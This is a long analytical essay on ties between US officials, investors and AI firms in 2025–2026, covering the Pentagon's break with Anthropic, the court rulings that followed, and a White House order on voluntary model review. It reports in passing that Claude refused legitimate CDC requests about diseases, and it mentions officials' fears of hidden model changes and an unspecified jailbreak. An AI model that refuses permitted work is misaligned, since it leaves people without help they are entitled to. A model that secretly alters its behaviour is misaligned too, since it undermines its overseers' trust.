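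The overlap between government roles and private AI investment began before Trump's second term. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Pentagon's innovation board in 2019, when he recommended wider use of other transaction agreements. Hegseth made them the default for software in 2025. It is impossible to say how much Schmidt's recommendation contributed to that decision, since Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz and many officials wanted the same thing. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Schmidt also led a national commission on AI, where critics objected that he was pressing for more military AI spending while investing in AI start-ups.

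Personal access may give Andreessen more influence than either seat. He said in December 2024 that he was spending about half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, helping to choose staff. The Revolving Door Project repeats a former White House official's claim that Andreessen Horowitz's chief lobbyist can veto any AI proposal. Such a veto would be the kind of nondecision-making that Bachrach and Baratz described, but one former official's word is not enough to establish it without a specific proposal that the lobbyist blocked.

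### Selling shares, waivers and part-time service

The conflict-of-interest law that covers the Army's part-time officers also covers these officials, and nominees who need Senate approval explain in an ethics agreement how they will comply. *Obadal steps into Army under secretary role, sheds Anduril stocks* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that Obadal revised his agreement in August 2025 to make clear that he would keep no Anduril stock. Selling the stock removes more of the conflict for him than it would for the Reserve officers, because he no longer works for the company, though Mills would still have called the sale a ritual.

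IBTimes UK reports that Michael made $24 million by selling xAI shares after the company's deal with the Pentagon, and that the stake was valued at $1 million when he took office. Officials disclose the value of their assets in broad ranges, so the true gain may be smaller. The Pentagon says he followed the rules. The sale ended the conflict, but until then he could have profited from decisions that raised xAI's value. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic's Rival* (2026), a report by the news outlet The Lever, reports that his disclosed investments included a multimillion-dollar stake in a direct competitor of Anthropic.

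These holdings don't prove that he favoured anyone. The Pentagon gave xAI the same contract ceiling in 2025 as its three rivals, and officials with no shares could also have wanted to break with Anthropic. But an official in his position should not have left the public unsure whether his holdings influenced him.

The largest sum at issue is in a lawsuit unrelated to AI, so a search for conflicts of interest limited to AI contracts would miss it. Ligado Networks, a satellite company backed by Cerberus, has been suing the Pentagon for $40 billion since 2023, two years before Feinberg arrived. The claim is fifty times the combined ceiling of the four AI agreements of 2025. Groz (2026) argues in *Top Defense Official Could Reap Windfall From DOD Settlement* that Feinberg could profit if the two sides settle.

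Sacks, by contrast, did not have to leave his firm. As a special government employee, he could take private pay for time he spent working for the government, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) explained in a letter questioning his service. The White House also gave him a waiver in March 2025. This was an interlock in the strict sense, and a closer one than that of the Army's part-time officers, because Sacks was writing national AI policy.

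This status allows 130 days of work a year. The limit counts days worked, not days since appointment, so a person could serve about two and a half days a week all year without breaking it. Critics point out that Sacks stayed for well over 130 days, but that alone doesn't show he exceeded the limit. A day counts if the employee is paid for it or does more than trivial work, so an adviser who takes calls about policy every evening could use up his allowance quickly. When Sacks left in March 2026, he said he had used up his time. No count of his days has been published, so outsiders can't check whether he reached the limit long before then.

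### Where the appointees came from

Of the eight people in the table, only Musk worked for a frontier AI firm, and nobody came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Three came from venture capital and one from private equity. Obadal and Kratsios came from companies that sell AI or autonomous weapons to the military, and Michael had made his career in consumer technology. On the science council, Brin has a clear tie to a frontier AI firm, and Zuckerberg does too if Meta counts as one, but both have only advisory seats.

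These appointments don't support the claim that AI firms themselves have fused with the state. Musk is the exception, because for about four months he ran xAI while holding a powerful government position, which is a direct example of the interlock Mills described. But that ended in May 2025, before his quarrel with Trump and before xAI got its Pentagon agreement, so the agreement is weak evidence that his government post won xAI the business.

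Investors connect the government to AI firms less directly. Andreessen Horowitz has backed both OpenAI and xAI, and put 40 per cent of its new capital in 2026 into AI companies. An investor with stakes in competing firms has little reason to care which of them wins a particular contract, but gains if the government buys more AI from all of them or regulates them all less. This incentive is closer to the convergence of interests that Mills described than a single company's wish to make a sale is.

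Thiel's circle now has a role like that of the investment bankers whom Mills counted among the go-betweens. Kratsios was chief of staff at Thiel's investment firm, Thiel Capital, and Masters also worked for Thiel. Wold works at the company Thiel co-founded, and Sacks is one of the former PayPal colleagues around him. These ties suggest that the government recruited from a fairly small circle, which Mills thought made people judge matters alike. They don't mean that these men take instructions from Thiel, or even agree with one another.

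Financiers have run the Pentagon before. According to the Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), which covers every defence secretary since 1947, three of the seven who served before 1961 had been bankers, one had led General Motors and another Procter & Gamble. Today's investors mostly serve one or more levels below the secretary. They also come from a different part of business, which makes its money by investing in young companies with unproven products.

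Sacks, one of the most prominent of these appointees, openly disagreed with the government about war, the subject that mattered most to Mills. In March 2026, while still the president's AI adviser, he said that the United States should "declare victory and get out" of the Iran war. Reuters called this a rare instance of a prominent figure in the administration wanting to leave the conflict. It is only one remark, but it counts against the idea that these men all see the world in military terms. It also suggests that advising the president on AI gave him little say over war.

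### Venture money and lobbying

Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to figures from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, reported by Bernice Yeung in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The figures depend heavily on which companies count as defence technology. The Silicon Valley Defense Group, for example, puts private investment in just a hundred leading companies at $86 billion in 2025, far more than PitchBook's venture capital total for the whole sector. The two clearly measure different things, so the upward trend is more reliable than the amounts.

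This is private money, not Pentagon spending, and it far exceeds the $5.8 billion earmarked for the nine AI companies in Yeung's count. The two figures cover different groups of companies, but the gap suggests that investors are investing in expectation of later sales. They therefore have a stake in a larger defence budget and quicker buying. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, compares the boom to the California Gold Rush, except that much of the money at stake belongs to taxpayers. He says that many start-ups will fail but that the total can keep growing as long as taxpayers accept a growing Pentagon budget. Dodd has encouraged the investors' hopes by telling industry that "the Department's checkbook is open" for companies that move quickly.

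The same nine companies increased their lobbying on defence from about $650,000 to $7.7 million a year over a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, they and their employees also gave about 60 per cent more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy. Yeung picked the companies for their ties to recent Pentagon awards, so their lobbying would probably have risen whether or not it helped them win contracts. These sums are still far below what the five largest traditional contractors spend.

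Senator Warren questioned Reflection AI's place on the Pentagon's classified networks with one of its investors, 1789 Capital, in mind. Donald Trump Jr. himself led that firm's investment in Reflection. The president's son holds no government post, so the rules on officials' shares don't apply to him. No public evidence shows that he asked for the Pentagon's agreement with Reflection or that officials acted to please him. But if officials knew who the investors were, they could have favored the company without being asked.

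### The argument for reuniting Silicon Valley and the Pentagon

The appointees and their allies have a serious case for bringing business into government. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, one of the executives in the Army Reserve, begins his argument with a Pentagon dinner in the autumn of 1993, now known as the "Last Supper", where William Perry, then deputy defence secretary, told about two dozen contractors to prepare for deep and lasting cuts. Mergers followed, and an industry of more than 75 companies shrank to five large ones, which now receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract spending. In his 2024 essay *The Defense Reformation*, Sankar argued that this consolidation separated defence from commercial innovation and left the United States badly prepared to compete with China. He calls for speed, competition and fewer rules.

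A law from the Clinton years requires the Pentagon to look for commercial products before building its own, but in 2016 Palantir had to sue the Army under that law to win a contract. Changing the rules alone won't help if officials don't know what they could buy or have no reason to look. Michael told the Senate that he would apply private-sector practices to make research faster and more efficient. On supply chains, Feinberg said that the Pentagon had to work more closely with private companies and needed people in government who "understand what drives their boards", as Olay reported for the Pentagon's news service.

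The history is more complicated than Sankar suggests. The dinner explains why the traditional contractors merged, but not why software companies stayed away. In the 1990s those companies could make far more money from consumers. Opposition to the Iraq war and Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance later added to their distrust. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations told Yeung that many defence leaders had seen the gap in commercial technology, but that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan took much of the money and attention. The gap is real, but the Pentagon's ignorance of business was only one cause, so appointing businesspeople can only be part of the solution.

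Investors also bring their own habits. Elke Schwarz, who studies military AI at Queen Mary University of London, argues that the Pentagon's new emphasis on speed, scale and risk serves the companies that venture capitalists fund. A venture fund can lose money on most of its companies if a few become enormously valuable, but an army can't write off failed weapons in the same way. Groz (2026), in *The Pentagon Buyout King*, reports critics' charge that Feinberg's "Wall Street playbook" has led to cronyism and waste. Feinberg responded in a Wall Street Journal interview that mistakes are part of making urgent changes. He is probably right that the Pentagon will buy old technology if it never risks a mistake.

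Sankar's argument is strongest for engineers and managers who have built such systems and know how to buy them, and weaker for investors who keep a financial interest in the result. The Pentagon could hire people with the same knowledge who sell their holdings before they start, as Obadal did. It would then be easier to believe that they were taking risks for the soldiers who depend on the weapons.

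## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In the contracts and appointments described so far, the AI firms and the Pentagon mostly wanted the same things. Early in 2026, however, Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept those limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. Both sides had a lot to lose. The lawsuits that followed put much of the evidence on the public record.

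### From security clearance to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next and sets out the facts that neither side disputed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. Its rules were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly meaning weapons that attack without a human decision. Both limits were in force when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after eighteen months of vetting, and when it signed the 2025 agreement.

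Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it had no technical means of enforcing the limits in its usage policy.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon wanted a new term that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. On January 9 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, which must have left Michael less room to compromise. The emails stayed polite, but the two sides argued in public. Amodei published an essay that warned of democracies abusing AI, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

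A conversation between Anthropic and a contractor added to the distrust. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeals court ruling at length, press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude. The record Lin reviewed did not show what worried the executive, or that Anthropic tried to stop anything.

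Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would issue a supply chain risk designation, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon, on national security grounds, exclude a supplier and bar contractors from using it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. It is hard to justify both threats, since a product is unlikely to be both a security risk and essential to the military.

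Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The paperwork for Anthropic's designation came later. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day.

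### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case is that the elected president and Congress should decide how the country fights, and nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could add its own moral conditions, a commander would have to know the terms of service of each piece of software he used. Somebody would also have to decide hard cases, such as how many people the government can watch before it becomes "mass" surveillance. Having to ask a supplier for an exception would be terrible during an attack. Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

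There was also some evidence that Claude's refusals could hinder government work. In 2025 Claude declined requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Anthropic argued that it knew how its models failed. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully protects Americans less than it seems to. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered several times to help it move to another supplier, which someone trying to control military operations would be unlikely to do.

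The Pentagon had a good reason to stop buying Claude, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. But that doesn't justify forbidding every military contractor to do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Anthropic's argument from expertise is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A developer can measure how often its model misidentifies a target, but it has no special knowledge of how much surveillance Americans should accept. Anthropic's argument about surveillance was political. A company may make such an argument, and decline a sale because of it, but it can't expect the government to defer to it as an expert.

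### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and each sent the company to a different court.

| | Section of the 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
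| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may hear such challenges |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25, 2026 |

Lin ruled that the 2011 law covers hidden attacks, not open insistence on a contract term. She also found very little evidence of danger. Michael's assessment had warned of "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war, but Anthropic can't change or switch off a model once it is on the military's systems, and the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and now argued only that it could not trust the company.

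The government told Lin it feared that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgments into a future model, whatever the contract said. The fear isn't absurd, because testing might miss such a change. But accepting Hegseth's terms would not have removed the risk, so his ultimatum makes little sense if this fear was the real reason.

Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped mandatory steps. The law required him to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he sent six identical letters to congressional committees without that explanation. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Instead, Michael assessed it while negotiating with the company.

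Lin also ruled that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism and by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The government admitted that no law supported Hegseth's order to contractors, though he had never withdrawn it. In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a diary of the July hearing, Parloff (2026) calls the designation unprecedented.

Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, sets out the definitions they relied on. To "manipulate" something is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" is to decline to allow. On these definitions, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating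 the product to deny a function. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

This reading also let the two judges answer Anthropic's point that it could not alter a model already in use. They reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic trains, and can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". They accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's every use of Claude. They held that he could give Anthropic its hearing afterwards because he needed to act quickly, and that he had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the competing risks.

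Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. In her opinion she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". On her reading, Congress was worried about deceptive acts by hostile people, and a contractor does not deceive anyone by openly enforcing its terms.

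Henderson seems to have the stronger argument. All the leading labs train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading every one of them could count as a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon would decide which to punish. The majority can fairly reply that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "adversary" in 2011, presumably for a reason. But even if any person can pose a risk, it doesn't follow that an honest refusal is one. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

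CCIA objects on more practical grounds, arguing that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to pressure American suppliers, because it treats openly stated licensing terms as hostile acts. CCIA speaks for companies that want to keep control of their terms, so its objection is unsurprising. Still, a software company deciding whether to sell to the Pentagon now has to consider that it could lose much more than the sale in a dispute over terms.

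The two rulings are compatible on what the laws mean, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one, but they conflict over why the government acted. In Michael's assessment, the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press, which partly supports both courts. The timing better supports Lin, because the record doesn't mention a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, even though Anthropic had stated its position privately for months.

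The judges didn't divide neatly by party. Biden appointed Lin, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling went against the 2011 designation,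 the president's wider ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Both rulings could face years of appeals.

### What exclusion cost and how quickly rivals replaced Claude

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even two billion would be ten times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The loss could far exceed the contract because the measures also affected Anthropic's other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company in alarm. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to another model for its non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration.

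Anthropic made these forecasts while asking for a court order, so it had reason to stress the worst case. Lin also blocked most of the measures on March 26, before they had taken full effect. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The court called the harm "a relatively contained risk" to one company, which did not justify judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The damage may still grow. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome have advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

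The dispute also hurt companies that had taken no part in it. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and might have to rebuild products that contained Claude or had been written with it.

The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, which ended at the start of September. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work done through Palantir had moved months earlier. The Pentagon would therefore finish slightly late at best, but half a year is fast for replacing software that war planners and intelligence analysts relied on.

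Michael said the change had "been great", and that users of Palantir's system liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, so his claims are weak evidence without test results. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took twenty minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. But the official attributed the difference to tools missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents, so this doesn't show that the replacements are worse. Michael was more convincing when he admitted that the Pentagon should never have relied on a single model, whoever made it.

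In February 2026 Anthropic had a very strong bargaining position because no other frontier model was yet in use on the classified networks. That advantage lasted only until replacements were installed, and each task that moved to another model gave the Pentagon less reason to compromise. Anthropic could hardly use its position in the meantime. Withdrawing Claude from troops at war would have confirmed Michael's fears, and Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition, which it had offered to do anyway.

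Anthropic's rivals had good reason not to join its refusal, because whoever agreed first would get the work. OpenAI reached its agreement for classified use within hours of the break. Anthropic's stand may still have influenced the terms, since OpenAI's agreement also mentions limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If he was right, the Pentagon gave up almost nothing; otherwise, OpenAI got both the business and part of what Anthropic had asked for.

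Anthropic regained some bargaining power when it had something the government could not easily get elsewhere. In April it announced Mythos, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. Lin saw this as a sign that officials did not really believe Anthropic was dangerous. It also suggests they were willing to make exceptions for a product they badly wanted.

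### Opposition inside Google and OpenAI

Employees have also tried to limit military uses of AI. In 2018, some four thousand Google employees protested Project Maven by signing a letter that said the company "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the Maven contract, then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

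The project went on without Google. Palantir now runs the software that grew out of it, the Maven Smart System, and the military used Claude in that system, among others, until 2026. The workers had kept Google out of the project, as they had asked, but military use of the technology kept growing.

The 2026 open letter by Google and OpenAI staff asked their leaders to refuse much the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. Some employees went further and took the unusual step of siding with a rival in court against a customer their own companies were trying to win. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed briefs supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. In San Francisco, 38 people working at major AI companies told Lin that the government's measures would discourage experts from openly discussing the risks of AI.

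Google and OpenAI took the classified work anyway. Their executives had watched Hegseth punish Anthropic, which gave them an obvious reason not to refuse him. But fear of Hegseth can't fully explain Google's choice, because Google had dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025, before the dispute. Military work had also become normal among its competitors. A company that withdrew in 2026 would have given up more than the one small contract at stake in 2018. It would have lost a place in a growing market and perhaps the government's goodwill.

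### A quarrel within an elite, or state command

Mills could have explained much of this as a quarrel within the elite, whose members he expected to be in frequent tension. The two sides agreed on far more than they disputed. Anthropic wanted the military to use its models, and it had accepted offensive cyber operations. People who had held command posts also took its side. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists supporting briefs from Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, and from former secretaries of the armed services, retired senior officers and former national security officials. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Panetta also supported the request for a rehearing.

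Mills was also right about where major decisions get made. Whether AI may kill without human control or watch a whole population is a major question, but the Pentagon and a few companies handled it through contract terms. Congress received Hegseth's letters and, according to Lin's order, did not ask for more information.

Mills's elite makes the major decisions together, but in this case the government decided alone and expelled the company. The former officials who defended Anthropic did not change the result, and they no longer hold the posts that, in Mills's account, gave them power. Dahl's procedure requires the elite's members to be named before the outcome is known, so one cannot rescue the theory by saying afterwards that Anthropic was never a member. In early February 2026 Anthropic had a secret clearance, the only frontier model in use on the classified networks and several former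 White House security officials on its staff, so anyone listing the AI firms in the elite at that time would have included it.

Pluralists can point to the range of groups that helped Anthropic, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians and trade associations for the industry competing to replace it. A judge then ruled against the president. This opposition was real and probably protected much of Anthropic's other business. But the Pentagon prevailed on the terms for military use. It kept its demand that all lawful uses be allowed and found other suppliers.

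Capture would mean that Anthropic's competitors had used the Pentagon against it, but nothing public shows that they asked for the break. Hegseth's January order also applied to every AI supplier, so it was an unlikely way to favour a few of them. The suspicion is still understandable, because Michael reportedly invested in one of the competitors, and OpenAI and xAI did gain from the break.

State command fits the outcome best, but only in part. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic never dropped its two limits. The government could not make the company comply, so it punished Anthropic and got what it wanted from others. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit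 Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the 2018 law allows such punishment, the Pentagon may seldom need to compel anyone, because companies will know the penalty for refusing before they negotiate.

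## Who decides on the release of powerful AI models

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic concerned one customer's terms. In the same months, officials and AI companies also argued over who should test a powerful new model and who should decide when its developer may release it. This is a major question, since a model that finds security flaws can help defend a country's networks or attack them. It also suits Dahl's test, because the people involved wanted different things and some of them said so in public.

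In Mills's theory, the power elite deciding on the release of powerful AI models would be the heads of the frontier AI firms, the Pentagon's leaders, and the president and his senior staff. If they do form such an elite, they should want roughly the same thing and get it over other people's objections.

### From an "FDA drug" to a voluntary review

The argument began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from general release because hackers could use it against critical infrastructure. The company shared it with the government and with selected technology companies and banks. The White House then reportedly stopped Anthropic from sharing it with more companies (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but the government did not apply the same scrutiny to it.

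Officials disagreed about what should replace this improvised arrangement. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went furthest. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying on May 6 that developers should release future models "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, replied that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*, she also tamped down Hassett's comments inside the administration.

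This comes close to a nondecision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, because an official with standing proposed licensing and another official apparently kept it from going further. But both worked for the president, so this was hardly an elite silencing outsiders. The proposal might have failed anyway. The legal journal Just Security argues that the administration could not have made licensing mandatory without an existing law to support it or a new one from Congress.

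By mid-May, officials had drafted an order for a voluntary review. Developers could give national security agencies a model up to 90 days before release, and one clause expressly ruled out any licence or permit. The National Cyber Director's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and others on May 19, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic indicated support. The White House invited the leaders of five companies to watch Trump sign the order on May 21, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

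David Sacks, who had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March, called Trump that morning and told him that a voluntary review would work like a licence, slow down American companies, and be easy for a later administration to make compulsory. Earlier that week, Sacks had attended briefings on the order and reportedly said he would not oppose it. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but took his objections seriously. They agreed that 90 days is a long delay in a fast-moving race, and that letting officials help choose a model's first users also lets them pick winners. They thought the danger of AI-assisted attacks justified these drawbacks.

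It is less clear how much the technology executives mattered. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk said on X that he had talked to Trump only after the decision and did not know what was in the order. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* attributes the industry's success to allies on the vice president's staff and at the National Economic Council, which is Hassett's own office. One of Axios' sources gave a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the callers told him what he already thought, and the calls are better evidence that they could reach him than that they influenced his decision.

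The victory lasted twelve days, until Trump signed the order in private on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), lists two notable changes. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Commerce Secretary joined the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

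Sacks praised the signed order because it forbade a new licensing scheme, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). But the draft he had helped to stop contained the same prohibition. The full title of CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* includes the claim that accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, "Still Rule the Roost". That is fair if the order is compared with Hassett's idea, but they gained only 60 days compared with the May draft.

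OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order that Musk, the head of xAI, reportedly helped to delay. Because the firms were divided, the episode is poor evidence that AI executives rule together. The clearer losers were supporters of government testing. More than 60 allies of Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing and 87 per cent wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. Nobody has suggested that voters wanted a voluntary scheme, though the sponsor's views are a reason for some caution about the figures.

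### What companies may decline

The text of the order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out a process with these steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.
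3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

A company can decline any of the last three without penalty under the order, and one that takes part does not have to wait for approval or fix what the government finds. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The test is also narrow, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

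The NSA's role settled a dispute inside the government. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing of AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tested them under voluntary agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the center had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The intelligence agencies wanted the job too, and largely got it. Officials then told the center to stop publishing its reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

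There are good reasons to involve the NSA, whose staff know far more about foreign hackers than staff at the Commerce center do and can use classified information. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and its director now decides which commercial products are powerful enough for special treatment. Commerce had handled this question before, so the change fits Mills's point that the military gains influence when leaders treat a problem as one of defence.

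On June 12, ten days after the voluntary scheme began, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), signed by five Democratic senators, says the government first cited an undisclosed security concern and later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It also says that, after private negotiations, some partners got Mythos 5 back on June 26 and Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30.

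On June 26 OpenAI also released GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. The company did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

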